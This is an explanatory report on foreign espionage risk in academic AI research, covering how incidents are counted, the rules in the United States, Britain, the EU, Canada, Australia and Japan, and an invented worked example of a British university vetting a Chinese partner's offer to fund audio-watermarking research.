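Some cases are never made public. An intelligence service that discovers an operation may prefer to watch it, and a university may keep quiet to protect its reputation. Other cases go undetected because nobody checks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported in *Research Security* (October 2026) that the NIH relies heavily on what researchers and institutions disclose. GAO found that the NIH generally doesn't verify these disclosures against outside sources unless it receives an allegation, and doesn't ask for all past affiliations. Such a system would easily miss a careful spy but might flag a professor who forgot to disclose something.

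Overestimates come mainly from broad definitions and from counting warning signs as incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Flag More Than 1,700 Possible Foreign Risks in Research* (2026) reports that five US agencies flagged more than 1,700 possible foreign risks among over 28,000 research proposals from small businesses in 2024 and 2025. That is about six flags per hundred proposals, and a flag is only a reason to look further. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, groups hacking, theft by employees and technology transfer disguised as collaboration into one Chinese campaign. This may be right about China's aims, but a total that combines all three is hard to interpret.

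Some sources benefit when the problem looks large. Vendors sell protection, security services need budgets, and members of Congress get attention by citing large numbers. Universities have the opposite interest because they depend on foreign students and partners.

The case counts also depend on where investigators look. China was the country of concern in about 89% of the NIH cases, and in all 53 that came from the FBI. China runs the largest recruitment programmes, but investigators who concentrate on scientists with Chinese ties will find few Russian or Iranian cases. GAO noted in a separate review that some people had accused agencies of discriminating against certain groups.

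Published figures almost certainly understate covert operations, which are designed to stay hidden. Figures that include every link to a listed institution probably overstate harmful collaboration. These errors don't cancel out, because they affect different things.

### The range of reasonable conclusions

The evidence shows that the threat is real. Courts have convicted academics of hiding foreign ties, the Sheffield Hallam documents record direct pressure, and a jury has found that an engineer stole AI secrets to benefit China. But the evidence does not justify treating most researchers with Chinese connections as agents. Even the broad Digital Science count links only 1.6% of federally funded researchers to a restricted entity, and most of those links are probably harmless.

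Between those limits, it is reasonable to believe that spying on academic AI is rare and that states concentrate on companies, which hold more valuable secrets. It is equally reasonable to believe that states constantly collect information from universities through visitors, indirect funding and friendly questions that never lead to a court case. If MI5 is right about CGTRI, the second view becomes much more plausible, because one funder reached more than 100 academics before the public heard of it.

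Undisclosed jobs and grants are probably much more common than stolen secrets, since funders keep finding them even with weak checks. Nobody can responsibly give a rate for AI research specifically, because an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If the rate is low, most of the people a screening system flags would be innocent.

Better data may come from Rice University in Texas, which won a government grant in September 2026 for the first national survey to measure foreign influence in American higher education.

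## What do governments require of research institutions?

Governments have made rules without a reliable count of incidents. Some list countries or institutions that researchers must avoid, while others ask officials or universities to judge each case. Governments also differ in whether their rules are binding or mostly advisory, and in whether they control people, research topics or partners.

A university can check a name against a list in a minute, but the list leaves out any organisation its compilers don't know about, and a single entry may cover both a missile laboratory and a medical school. An institution can distinguish between the two by judging each case individually, if it has staff who understand the subject and the country. Governments can issue advice easily, but the universities that follow it are often those already worried about foreign state threats.

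| Place | How officials identify risk | Legal force | What they mainly control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Published lists, plus review of individual proposals | Conditions on federal money; export law | Partners and researchers' outside ties |
| United Kingdom | Mostly case by case | Law on exports, visas and investment; advice on partnerships | People and technology |
| European Union | Case by case, with country limits in some grants | Advice, apart from export law and grant rules | Mostly left to member states |
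| Canada | Lists of subjects and institutions, used together | Condition of federal grants | Subjects and partners |
| Australia | Case by case, with a ministerial veto | Law | Agreements with foreign state bodies |
| Japan | Tests of a person's employer and foreign income | Export law | People |

### Disclosure and training in the United States

The United States attaches most of its research security rules to federal funding. Grant applicants must declare their other jobs and all their research support, foreign and domestic. By February 2026, six large funders, including the National Science Foundation and the Pentagon, were using the same disclosure forms, according to the Association of American Universities' summary *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026). This should make it easier to notice when a researcher gives two funders different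 answers.

Universities must tell the Department of Education about foreign gifts and contracts above $250,000. Those with NSF funding must also report support of $50,000 or more associated with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

Several funders also require researchers to certify that they do not belong to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". The term covers, for example, a paid foreign post that obliges the researcher to hand over unpublished work or hide the arrangement. Charles Lieber's Thousand Talents contract was legal when he signed it. The Pentagon now names that programme as a threat, and it cannot fund a project whose key staff belong to a malign programme.

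The Department of Energy made security training compulsory in May 2025, followed by the National Science Foundation in December 2025, the National Institutes of Health in May 2026 and NASA in August 2026. Most of these funders require senior researchers to have completed the training within the 12 months before they apply for funding.

The requirement for whole universities has taken longer to implement. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 led to a rule that institutions with more than $50 million a year in federal research funding must run a research security programme covering cybersecurity, foreign travel, staff training and export controls. As of February 2026, funders had not yet started asking universities to certify that they had one. The threshold covers the large universities where most American academic AI research happens, but it would exclude a small college with one excellent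 AI group.

None of these conditions apply to an AI project without federal money, but export law does. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as a "deemed export", which may need a licence. Research intended for open publication is usually exempt, so the rules don't cover most academic AI research. Sharing an unpublished missile guidance system with a foreign citizen would need a licence, whatever the source of funding.

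### The 1286 list

The Pentagon's list of foreign institutions takes its name from section 1286 of the 2019 defence act. MeriTalk reports that the current version, released on 23 July 2026, names 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. According to *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), the Pentagon may not fund fundamental research that involves a listed institution, its employees or its equipment from the 2026 fiscal year. Fundamental research means basic or applied work whose results scientists normally publish, so the ban applies to open research that export controls do not cover.

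The July update added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, according to the University of Regina's *Newsline Research Security* (2026). Both are major centres of AI research. Other entries include Harbin Institute of Technology, Moscow State University, Iran's Sharif University of Technology and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology.

The list has some odd omissions, including Peking University and Zhejiang University. The only part of Tsinghua University it includes is a centre that studies international security. Under this list alone, an American computer vision group could lose a partner at Fudan but keep one at Tsinghua who does the same work. The list also omits CGTRI, the institute named in MI5's September alert.

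Pentagon officials assess each proposal using a table of risk factors, the decision matrix published by the Department of War (2026). It forbids active research collaboration with anyone on any of 13 lists, including the 1286 list. Older or weaker ties lead to safeguards instead of a ban. If a key researcher held a post at a listed institution in the past five years, or wrote papers with someone there, officials must reduce the risk before they award the money, using safeguards chosen case by case. Under the matrix, joint papers alone are not a reason to refuse funding, and the Pentagon can waive the ban for an individual grant if it decides that this serves national security.

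The matrix applies to people who contribute significantly to designing or carrying out the project, and its definition of a foreign affiliation leaves out undergraduate and graduate students. A visiting doctoral student from Beihang University, which is on the list, might therefore have an account on the group's computing cluster without being covered by the check.

### The Pentagon's review of 30 universities

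In January 2026 the Pentagon announced in *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* that it would enforce its rules more strictly. It said it would carry out more annual spot checks of grants, keep a shared record of risk reviews and use automated monitoring where feasible. It would also assess cases that congressional committees had raised.

On 17 August the Pentagon formally notified 30 American universities that they had to review their academic, financial and research ties with institutions on the 1286 list (Department of War, 2026). The order also covered organisations associated with renamed Confucius Institutes, the Chinese-funded language and culture centres. Each university had to work out whether those ties exposed sensitive or export-controlled research, then put safeguards in place, which could mean ending a partnership. The universities had to report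 back by 31 August.

Fortune (2026) reported that universities risked losing funding if they failed to comply. The funding came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Research Laboratory, according to Physics World, which noted that losing these grants could close entire research groups. DARPA has funded AI research since the 1960s. DefenseScoop reported that the 30 universities included Portland State University, Stony Brook University and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and that the Pentagon had not said why it chose them.

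The Pentagon announced on 19 October that all 30 universities had "fully mitigated" the relationships it had identified with institutions on the July list, according to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026). Together they had taken more than 80 "termination-related actions". The department praised seven universities for moving quickly: Oklahoma State, Penn State, North Carolina at Chapel Hill, South Carolina, Southern California, Texas at Austin and Virginia Tech. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, warned that institutions falling short of the standards were "on notice".

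The total of 80 includes both ended ties with listed institutions and precautions against organisations that are not on the list. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the results the same day. *Moolenaar* (2026), his press release from the Select Committee on the CCP, described them as the termination of more than 80 collaborations with "Chinese entities of concern". The Pentagon's wording does not support that description, since its list also covers Russia and Iran and its count includes precautionary steps.

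Virginia Tech, for example, ran a joint undergraduate programme with Xidian University, a listed institution in Xi'an known for electronics. It had decided in 2025 to wind the programme down and had stopped admitting students, but those already enrolled could continue until 2029. After the Pentagon's order, it moved the closure up to the end of the current academic year, according to IANS's *US university fast-tracks closure of joint programme with Chinese institution* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report. It was unclear what would happen to the remaining students.

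Virginia Tech also had to explain recent papers written with Shandong University, which was added to the list only in July. Virginia Tech told the Pentagon that the papers came from earlier work and that active collaboration had ended in 2019. Anyone who searched a publication database would have seen what looked like a current collaboration.

The review showed that the threat to funding worked. Universities had two weeks to act and a lot of defence money at stake, so few would have fought to keep a minor partnership. The result is much weaker evidence that the partnerships were dangerous, because a university under that pressure would probably end harmless ones too. The total also does not show how many of the ties involved AI.

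On 23 October, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry accused the United States in reply of "overstretching the concept of national security" and making groundless accusations against Chinese research institutions, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions* (2026). The ministry argued that the measures forced American institutions to take sides and would also damage American science. It called on Washington to stop immediately and said China would take unspecified "necessary steps" to protect its institutions. The reply did not address the Pentagon's claims about particular universities.

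### The SIRA Act

The Pentagon's ban covers only Pentagon funding, so an AI group can still work with Fudan on an NSF grant. In May 2026, Moolenaar and Senator Jim Banks introduced the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act to close that gap. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research From China* (2026) describes the bill as turning the administration's executive actions into law.

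The U.S. House of Representatives' version, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), would forbid anyone to use a federal research award to collaborate with a listed entity or "an individual associated with such an entity". It names 14 government lists and allows the president and three cabinet secretaries to add more. Some of the lists, such as the one for companies tied to forced labour in Xinjiang, have little to do with research. An agency head could waive the ban for national security, or for an essential scientific or public health purpose that the researchers could not reasonably achieve otherwise. The agency would have to notify Congress within 30 days.

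The proposed SIRA Act defines collaboration broadly to include joint projects, co-authorship, shared data, access to software, visiting posts and joint supervision of students. *Proposed SIRA Act May Signal Expanded Restrictions on Foreign Research Collaborations* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Choate, warns that this definition would cover routine activities.

The hardest question for AI researchers is what counts as giving someone access to software. If a group with a federal grant posts its code publicly and an engineer at a listed company downloads it, the two have hardly collaborated in the ordinary sense, but they might have if the engineer then reports a fault and the group accepts a correction. The bill does not settle this or define "associated", and leaves the details to guidance from the White House science office. Work a researcher does outside a federal award is not covered,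 although it may be hard to prove which work belonged to which project.

Moolenaar's earlier proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SAFE Research Act* (2025), was tougher on individuals. It would have denied grants to researchers if they or their collaborators had been affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity" in the previous five years, with an exception for ties that ended by a set date. SIRA has no such look-back period and restricts how people may use the money rather than who may receive it.

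Congress had not passed SIRA by mid-October 2026, when Moolenaar released the Select Committee on the CCP's *How to Stop China’s Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026). The report urges Congress to pass SIRA. It also calls for closer monitoring after grants are awarded and for funders to make more use of their power to exclude researchers from future grants. SIRA's contents could still become law through the annual defence act, where Congress has put most of its research security rules. An amendment filed with the U.S. House of Representatives in 2026 used the same set of lists. The defence bill for the coming year, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), had not become law by 8 December. If SIRA does not pass in some form before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

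### The United Kingdom

British law controls exports, visas and investment, but mostly leaves universities to choose their own partners. Britain has no equivalent of the 1286 list. MI5's alert about CGTRI was a rare case of the authorities publicly naming a research funder, and the new power to designate state-linked bodies could lead to more.

Export controls apply to unpublished technology that someone sends abroad. British law has no general rule on deemed exports, so a lecturer in Britain can usually explain controlled technology to a foreign student in person without a licence. The main exception is for weapons of mass destruction.

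The British Foreign Office's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) requires many foreign postgraduates and researchers to obtain a certificate before they can get a visa for work in sensitive subjects. For research students, these subjects include AI and computer science. Officials look at the person's background, funding and proposed research, and do not publish a list of universities whose graduates they refuse. Citizens of the EU, the United States and several other allied countries are exempt. ATAS also doesn't cover people who never come to Britain, so a collaborator in Shanghai who shares a code repository with a group in Leeds doesn't need a certificate.

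The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block deals that threaten national security. A buyer must notify the government before taking a large enough stake in a company, including a university spin-off, that works in certain fields. AI is one of these fields, but its legal definition concentrates on robotics, cybersecurity, and systems that identify or track people and objects. Ministers can also examine the sale or licensing of technology. In July 2022 they blocked a deal under the Act for the first time, stopping the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. The Act covers deals, so it would not have stopped the Manchester researchers from publishing the designs.

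The stricter tier of Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme can require people to register a research project they carry out in Britain at the direction of a foreign state body. China was not in that tier in February 2026, so an AI project for a Chinese ministry would need registration only if it involved political influence.

For everything else, universities can get advice from the Research Collaboration Advice Team (RCAT), which the government set up in 2021. A research office can ask RCAT about the risks of a proposed partnership. The team cannot approve or forbid the project, and the university remains responsible for the decision. RCAT belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government abolished in July 2026, according to the University of Regina. UKRI, the main public research funder, also expects grant holders to assess their foreign partners.

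The government has also planned a research security strategy. Until ministers turn it into law or grant conditions, an AI group in Britain can lawfully publish with almost any civilian university in the world. The offences in the National Security Act still apply if the partner turns out to be working for a foreign intelligence service.

### The European Union and its members

The EU's main statement on the subject is a non-binding Council recommendation from May 2024. The Council asked member states to set up support services for universities, and asked funders to consider security when they assess proposals. It didn't name hostile countries, and advised institutions to assess the risks of each partner and project individually. AI gets special attention because in October 2023 the European Commission named it as one of the four technologies most likely to present sensitive and immediate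 risks, along with semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology.

EU export law is binding and covers transfers of knowledge as well as goods, but its control list includes little AI software. James and colleagues compared the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden for the British government. They found doubts about how well universities apply the law, particularly to knowledge transferred without a physical shipment, for example in a video call.

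The Commission is stricter about research it funds itself. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, does not normally pay Chinese participants, who must bring their own funding. Its 2023–24 rules also barred organisations based in China from "innovation actions", projects that build and test products close to the market. The Commission can limit other calls to the EU and associated countries if it considers the technology strategic. These limits apply only within the programme, so European researchers can still write a paper on the same subject with an excluded Chinese university, using national funding or none.

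Most decisions therefore fall to national governments, which James and colleagues found at very different stages in early 2025. In nearly every country, some institutions had mature checks while others, often smaller or less international, had much weaker ones. No country had made research security routine across its whole system. Only a few had a central advice team like RCAT, and none had an equivalent of ATAS, although some were considering vetting foreign researchers and students. The study recommends that governments agree on common standards and collect evidence on which checks work. The second recommendation suggests that governments had little such evidence when they wrote their policies.

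The Netherlands opened a central advice desk in 2022 and put a draft screening law out for consultation in 2025. The law would require researchers and master's students to pass a background check before working with sensitive knowledge. Its effect would depend heavily on how officials define the sensitive fields. A definition that included all machine learning would cover thousands of people who do nothing dangerous, while one limited to military uses would miss general methods that armies can adapt.

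France and Sweden have security laws that apply to institutions doing certain sensitive work. In France, the state can designate a laboratory as a restricted zone, which newcomers need official clearance to enter. This lets the government protect one AI group without vetting the whole computer science department. The restrictions don't apply outside the zone, even to colleagues who know the same techniques.

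### Canada

Canada combines a list of subjects with a list of institutions. Since May 2024 the federal research councils have refused grants for work that would advance a listed sensitive technology if anyone named on the project is currently affiliated with, or receives support from, a listed research organisation. The first list of institutions had about 100 entries in China, Russia and Iran, including many military universities.

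AI, including machine learning, computer vision and language processing, is one of 11 broad technology areas on the other list. The rule covers research that develops the technology but not research that merely uses it. A historian could apply for a grant to sort old letters with an existing language model, even if a co-applicant held a post at a listed university. A computer scientist who proposed to build a better language model with the same co-applicant would be refused. It is less clear whether the rule covers a biologist who has to adapt a model substantially to make it work on proteins.

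The Canadian test is narrower than the Pentagon's, which bars work with a listed partner in any subject. It is also more lenient about past affiliations, because a researcher can resign from a listed institution and then apply. It does not cover privately funded AI research. Since 2021, Canada has required a separate risk assessment for federal grants that involve a company, and officials judge those case by case.

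### Australia and Japan

Australian universities must notify the foreign minister of agreements with foreign governments, and with foreign universities that a government substantially controls. A 2020 law lets the minister cancel any that conflict with Australia's foreign policy. This power covers every subject, so it applies to AI partnerships whether or not the work is judged sensitive. It generally doesn't cover agreements with commercial companies, which excludes some of China's strongest AI laboratories. Since March 2025, it has also been an offence to share controlled military or dual-use technology within Australia with citizens of many other countries without a permit.

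Japan pays more attention to who employs or funds a researcher. Until 2022, foreigners who had lived in Japan for six months could generally receive controlled technology there without a licence. The government then reinterpreted its export law, and a university now needs a licence to share such technology with anyone, including a Japanese citizen, who works for a foreign government or receives at least a quarter of their income from one. The rule could cover a doctoral student on a foreign state scholarship, whom a check on nationality alone might not distinguish from a classmate paid by the university. As in the other countries, the rule does not cover AI methods that a research group has already published.

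## How is a research partner checked, step by step?

A British university's research office has to check for itself whether a foreign laboratory is what it appears to be, because national rules contain little information about particular laboratories. It does this mostly from public sources, preferably before anyone shares unpublished work.

This invented example, in which Lanhe University and all the findings about it are fictional, shows how a competent office would check a research partner. A speech laboratory at Lanhe University in China offers a language and audio group at a British university £400,000 over two years for research on watermarking AI-generated sound. Watermarking adds a faint signal that people can't hear but software can detect, so that a phone could warn its owner that a voice is synthetic.

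### Deciding how thorough to be

The University of Aberdeen's *Trusted Research Due Diligence* describes two levels of checking. The standard check covers new overseas partners on grants. The researcher completes a short form before applying and a full questionnaire before accepting the money. The enhanced check is for riskier work, such as research that might need an export licence, falls within one of the 17 sensitive sectors in Britain's investment law, or involves an emerging technology that raises security concerns. It applies to seminars and exploratory conversations as well as funded projects.

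Someone still has to notice that a project needs the enhanced check. Aberdeen relies on researchers to report their own plans and on office staff to spot risky contracts. The University of Bath also looks for export control problems in applications for ethical approval, according to Topley's *Why Trusted Research Matters Now*. This catches some projects before any contract exists, but a group that works only with public recordings may never need ethical approval.

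The researcher can answer the first questions without special training. The University of Glasgow's *Due Diligence Assessments* asks whether the researcher already knows the partner and whether the proposal fits what both sides normally study. Its warning signs include an unusually generous offer, a partner who wants control over the research or its results, and secrecy about the final customer.

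In the invented case, the professor met the laboratory's director at a conference, and both have published on speech for years. The draft contract is less reassuring because it would give Lanhe the code three months before publication and let Lanhe alone decide who else may use it. The research topic and these terms are enough for the research office to start an enhanced check.

### Finding every party and the source of the money

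The Government of Canada's *Conducting Open Source Due Diligence for Safeguarding Research Partnerships* advises starting with what the researcher already knows, then turning each gap into a small task with a named source. For example, someone can finish "Look up the owners of the company that shares the laboratory's address" in one sitting, whereas "Find out about Lanhe" is too vague.

The office asks Lanhe for the registration number and legal name, in Chinese characters, of every organisation involved. The reply includes a software company that the English draft left out, which runs the laboratory jointly with the university.

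Company registries show a firm's directors, shareholders and subsidiaries. The Canadian guide lists many free ones, including OpenCorporates, which covers nearly 200 million companies in 140 jurisdictions. The office finds that a provincial investment fund owns a fifth of the software company. State funds hold shares in many ordinary Chinese companies, so this alone is not alarming. A registry can't show whether a shareholder is acting for someone else.

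Universities and state institutes have no shareholders, so the office has to trace their money in other ways. Scientists usually thank their funders at the end of a paper and often give a grant number. The office reads these acknowledgements in 40 of the laboratory's recent papers. Most name national or provincial science funds, but three name a communications research institute that has no website.

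Acknowledgements cover only past work, and Wonkhe points out that the ultimate source of an overseas partner's funding is very hard to trace. The office therefore asks Lanhe in writing where the £400,000 comes from. Lanhe sends a grant letter from the provincial science department. Lanhe also says that the communications institute paid for an earlier project that has ended, but provides no documents about that project. The office records the institute's involvement as unresolved.

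Teperik and Denisa-Liepniece (2026), in *10 Key Lessons from the 10th Annual Seminar on Academic Security*, warn that research foundations, industry associations and think tanks sometimes act as intermediaries for a state. The office therefore also looks up the association that organised the conference where the professor and the director met, and finds nothing unusual.

### Checking the people

The office next examines everyone who would work on the project, in this case the laboratory's director, two researchers and a doctoral student who would visit Britain for six months. Papers and patents show where people worked and with whom. Chinese-language web pages often give a fuller career history than the English versions, and the Internet Archive may hold pages that an institution has since deleted.

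The director's English biography begins with the move to Lanhe in 2015. The Chinese version adds five earlier years at an army engineering university, which papers from that period confirm. The Canadian guide treats information that conflicts with a partner's own account as a possible warning sign, but English biographies are often just shorter. The office asks the director, who confirms the earlier job. The job counts as a risk but does not rule out the project.

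This kind of search can easily become intrusive or unfair. The University of Alberta's *Responsible Open Source Due Diligence Protocol* (2025) bars its staff from using any social media except LinkedIn and requires them to confirm anything damaging with a second source. It also forbids them to collect personal information with the intent to discriminate. Routine checks on partnerships need no individual approval, but the university's director of research security must approve a check on someone's affiliations.

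### Looking for military and intelligence ties

The office starts by checking the restricted-entity lists. The University of Glasgow refers its researchers to the US Entity List and the US list of military end users, although neither binds a British university as British law does. Lanhe is on neither list.

For Chinese institutions, many offices also use the China Defence Universities Tracker, a database run by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department. ASPI's *Frequently asked questions* explains that the tracker rates institutions from low to very high risk by how close they are to China's military and security services. The factors include defence laboratories, supervision by the defence industry ministry, and past involvement in espionage. ASPI describes the ratings as an aid to decisions and "not a blacklist".

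The tracker has 186 entries and records the level of secret work that institutions are cleared to do. It rates Peking University, which is not on the Pentagon's 1286 list, as high risk. However, ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* notes that the tracker does not rate the Chinese Academy of Sciences or its institutes, which do a great deal of AI research. The tracker keeps some broken links because they are the last public evidence of an institution's security clearance.

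The tracker rates Lanhe as medium risk because of a defence laboratory in its materials department. To check the speech laboratory itself, the office searches Lanhe's Chinese-language website for the laboratory's name alongside the words for "national defence". It excludes pages about the military training that Chinese universities give new students, because they would otherwise fill the results. It finds no defence projects in the speech laboratory.

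Procurement notices can show who buys a partner's technology. Chinese public bodies publish many of their tenders and the names of the winners, though military buyers reveal less. ASPI includes procurement data and defence contracts in its paid profiles. In the invented case, a notice shows that a provincial police force bought speaker identification software from the company that co-runs the laboratory. This is a human rights concern as well as a security one, because the police could use the software to recognise a dissident's voice on a recorded call.

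When a search finds nothing, the Canadian guide advises repeating it in another database and then trying to disprove the reassuring conclusion. Staff should also record what they searched and when, so that a colleague can repeat the check.

### Matching names

All these searches depend on recognising the same person or institution in different records. Chinese names lose information when written in the Latin alphabet. "Zhang Wei" can stand for several different names in Chinese characters, and some of those belong to huge numbers of people. One person's name can also be spelled several ways. The same surname is usually spelled Chen in Beijing, Chan in Hong Kong and Tan in Singapore, while a Russian called Юрий may publish as Yuri, Yury or Iurii. Journals also shorten first names to initials or reverse the name order.

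A search for the exact spelling of a name will miss some of the person's records, but allowing for variations will also return other people's. The office therefore compares several facts, such as the characters of the name, employers, dates, co-authors and subject. An ORCID number, a personal identifier that many researchers put on their papers, also helps if the person has one.

The visiting student from Lanhe appears to have written papers on missile guidance at a listed university. The name matches even in Chinese characters. But the papers date from 2009, and the student's CV shows they started university in 2016, so they would have been a child at the time. The office rules out the match and records why, so that the next person to check does not raise the same concern.

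Institutions are also hard to search for, because one Chinese name can have several English translations. MI5's alert about CGTRI gave its Chinese name, 中国通用技术研究院. The last three characters can mean "research institute" or "academy", which explains its other English name, China Academy of General Technology. Wonkhe used a third version, "Research Institution". Searching for one version in quotation marks would miss papers that use the others.

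Institutes also merge and change their names, but their old papers keep the old names. Some names are meant to mislead. According to ASPI, the People's Liberation Army sent more than 2,500 scientists to work and train at foreign universities between 2007 and 2017, and some of them used civilian cover. One well-known alias is the Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute, a civilian-sounding name that researchers at the army's Information Engineering University have put on their papers.

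A careful office records each partner's Chinese name, registration number, former names, English name variants, postal address and email domain. The address can be the most useful of these, because an unfamiliar institute should be checked further, whatever its name, if it shares a building with a military university.

### What screening software can do

Several companies sell software that automates much of this searching. Alberta uses two, Kharon Clearview and Dimensions Research Security, to gather public information in one place and produce reports. AI-based tools of this kind can match authors to restricted-entity lists, as Digital Science did in its study, and map the links between people, funders and institutions. Language models can also translate and summarise a Chinese website within minutes.

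The software saves time, but it can confuse names and miss institutes just as a person can. A language model can also turn a vague sentence about "cooperation" into a definite claim of a military partnership. Alberta requires its staff to validate the results, but its protocol gives no error rates for either product.

A university could measure this itself by running the software on partners it has already checked by hand. It should count both the ties the software missed and the people it wrongly flagged, because a tool that flags almost everyone will miss very little. In the Lanhe case, the software finds the director's army job in seconds, but it attributes the missile papers to the student and overlooks the communications institute.

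### Judging how sensitive the subject is

A partner's background matters more if the research could do harm. The office needs the professor's help to judge this, because staff who are good at tracing companies may not know what an audio watermark could do.

Watermarking can use almost the same technology as steganography, one of the subjects in MI5's alert, because both hide data in a recording. A watermark usually carries little data but has to survive editing and compression, while a spy's hidden message has to carry more data and, most importantly, go unnoticed.

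Suppose the watermark carries 16 bits a second, enough to identify the AI system that made the recording. A ten-minute phone call would then carry 9,600 bits, or about 1,200 letters, which is enough for some 200 words of instructions to an agent. Because the watermark has to survive phone compression, the hidden message would survive it too.

In its proposal, Lanhe asks the group to increase the amount of hidden data and to make that data harder for other people's software to find. The first aim could have a commercial use, such as storing more detail about where a recording came from. The second is harder to explain, since a public warning system works better if everyone can detect the mark. Making the mark harder to find suits steganography much better than the project's stated purpose.

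### Legal checks and government advice

The office then works out which laws apply. It checks whether the unpublished code counts as controlled information-security software, whether the investment law covers the licence Lanhe wants, and whether the student needs clearance to study in Britain. Since MI5's alert about CGTRI, it also has to consider whether someone could reasonably suspect that the money came from a foreign intelligence service.

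Public sources don't always have enough information to assess a partner. *What's next for national security and research?* (Brown, 2022), based on interviews with 36 people in universities, sector groups and government, found that universities had little usable intelligence about the threats they faced, while the government had plenty that it couldn't publish. A university can get some benefit from that intelligence by asking the government about a particular partner. When Aberdeen finds little information about an organisation, for example, it may request a check from the Export Control Joint Unit, which handles export licences.

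RCAT, a government team, gives broader advice on partnerships, and researchers reach it through their institution's nominated contact. It has 19 staff, 13 of them advisers (Research Collaboration Advice Team, 2026). AI is among the subjects it advises on most. Between March 2022 and March 2026 it worked with more than 155 institutions and managed over 500 cases, or about three per institution in four years. Universities therefore handle most partnerships without its detailed help. The Independent reported that the government announced another, more proactive advisory service in February 2026. But in November MPs still thought the British system lacked "agility and speed", according to Times Higher Education's *UK response to research security threats ‘lacks agility and speed’* (2026).

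It makes sense for the office to ask the government once it has finished its own search and can put a precise question. In the Lanhe case, it asks whether the government has concerns about the university, the software company or the unexplained communications institute. The government replies that it has none on record. This is helpful but does not prove that the institute is harmless, because the government may not be familiar with it either.

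### Scoring the risk

The Canadian guide states that there is no standard recipe for assessing risk. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *National Security Guidelines for Research Partnerships* (2023) covers sensitive research areas and partner risks in separate annexes, and many scoring systems are built around that distinction. The invented university uses a simple system that scores four factors from 1 (low) to 5 (high). It scores the project as Lanhe proposed it, then again with the changes the office wants.

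| Factor | As proposed | With changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the research | 4 | 2 |
| Partner and people | 3 | 3 |
| Source of the money | 3 | 2 |
| Access to data, code and computers | 4 | 1 |
| Total out of 20 | 14 | 8 |

At this university, a project that scores 12 or more can't go ahead without changes, and one that scores 7 to 11 needs safeguards and senior approval. The score for partner and people stays the same because a contract can't change the director's past or the company's customers. The score for the money falls after the government's reply, but not to 1, because Lanhe never produced documents about the institute.

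A project funded by a known intelligence service would score only 8 in total if everything else about it were harmless, so the university stops any project that scores 5 on a single factor, whatever the total. The scores mainly help staff treat similar cases alike and explain their decisions. They are still judgements, and another office might reasonably give Lanhe's director a 2 or a 4.

### Choosing the safeguards

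Each safeguard should address a specific problem that the check found. The most important one here limits the scope of the research. The contract covers a 16-bit watermark that identifies AI-generated speech, and it excludes work on hiding more data or evading detection. The British group will also publish a detector that anyone can use, which makes the watermark a poor way to send secret messages. A skilled team could still retrain the published system for that purpose.

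The group will use only public speech recordings and keep the project on a separate server. Nobody at Lanhe gets an account on the university's main computing cluster. The visiting student can use the separate server until the last day of the visit, when the account closes. These limits protect the group's other projects, but they can't stop the student learning from conversations in the laboratory.

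The publication terms remove Lanhe's early access to the code, which it receives on the same day as the public. Lanhe can read a draft paper for 30 days before publication, but may only ask the group to remove Lanhe's own confidential information. Publishing the code also makes export control simpler.

Finally, the university can end the contract at once if the ownership or funding changes, if Lanhe doesn't answer a question about either within 30 days, or if the government advises it to stop. The £400,000 will arrive in four payments of £100,000, six months apart, so the university never holds much money that it might have to return. When Imperial College London ended its agreement with the Jiangsu Automation Research Institute in March 2021, it had to return all the upfront funding. It did so after considering export control law and consulting the government, according to Infosecurity Magazine's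 *China Attempted Covert Military Drone Tie-Up With UK University*.

### Who decides, and how long it takes

At Aberdeen, the lead researcher fills in the form, and the research office runs the searches with help from other departments. The office then makes a recommendation to senior colleagues, who can approve the project, ask for more information or safeguards, refer it for a licence or expert advice, or refuse it. In a standard check, the head of the researcher's school makes the final decision, so the person judging the risk may also benefit from the grant.

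The searches take some skill. Alberta employs specialists who must complete courses in open-source investigation, privacy law and the government's research security rules. A small university may have one person who does the searches alongside other work and who may not read Chinese.

Aberdeen tells researchers to allow six to eight weeks for an enhanced check. An export licence usually takes about three more months, and one took over six. A project that needs both could wait around five months, and the researchers can't export anything the licence covers in the meantime. The Lanhe project doesn't need a licence, so the office finishes in eight weeks. The senior reviewers approve the project with the safeguards, and Lanhe accepts them. If Lanhe had insisted on including the work on evading detection, the university would have refused the money.

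### Checking again

A partner that was low risk when the contract began may become riskier later. When the Pentagon updated its list in July 2026, for example, any check made against it in June became out of date. Universities don't always allow for this. Aberdeen's standard procedure requires a new check on a previous partner only if someone has raised a concern. Glasgow does warn its researchers that even an old friend can become a greater risk after changing employer or country.

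A full investigation every few months would be too much work, so the office repeats only the quick searches. For Lanhe, it checks the lists, the company's owners and the laboratory's latest acknowledgements before each payment. It also checks anyone who joins the project.

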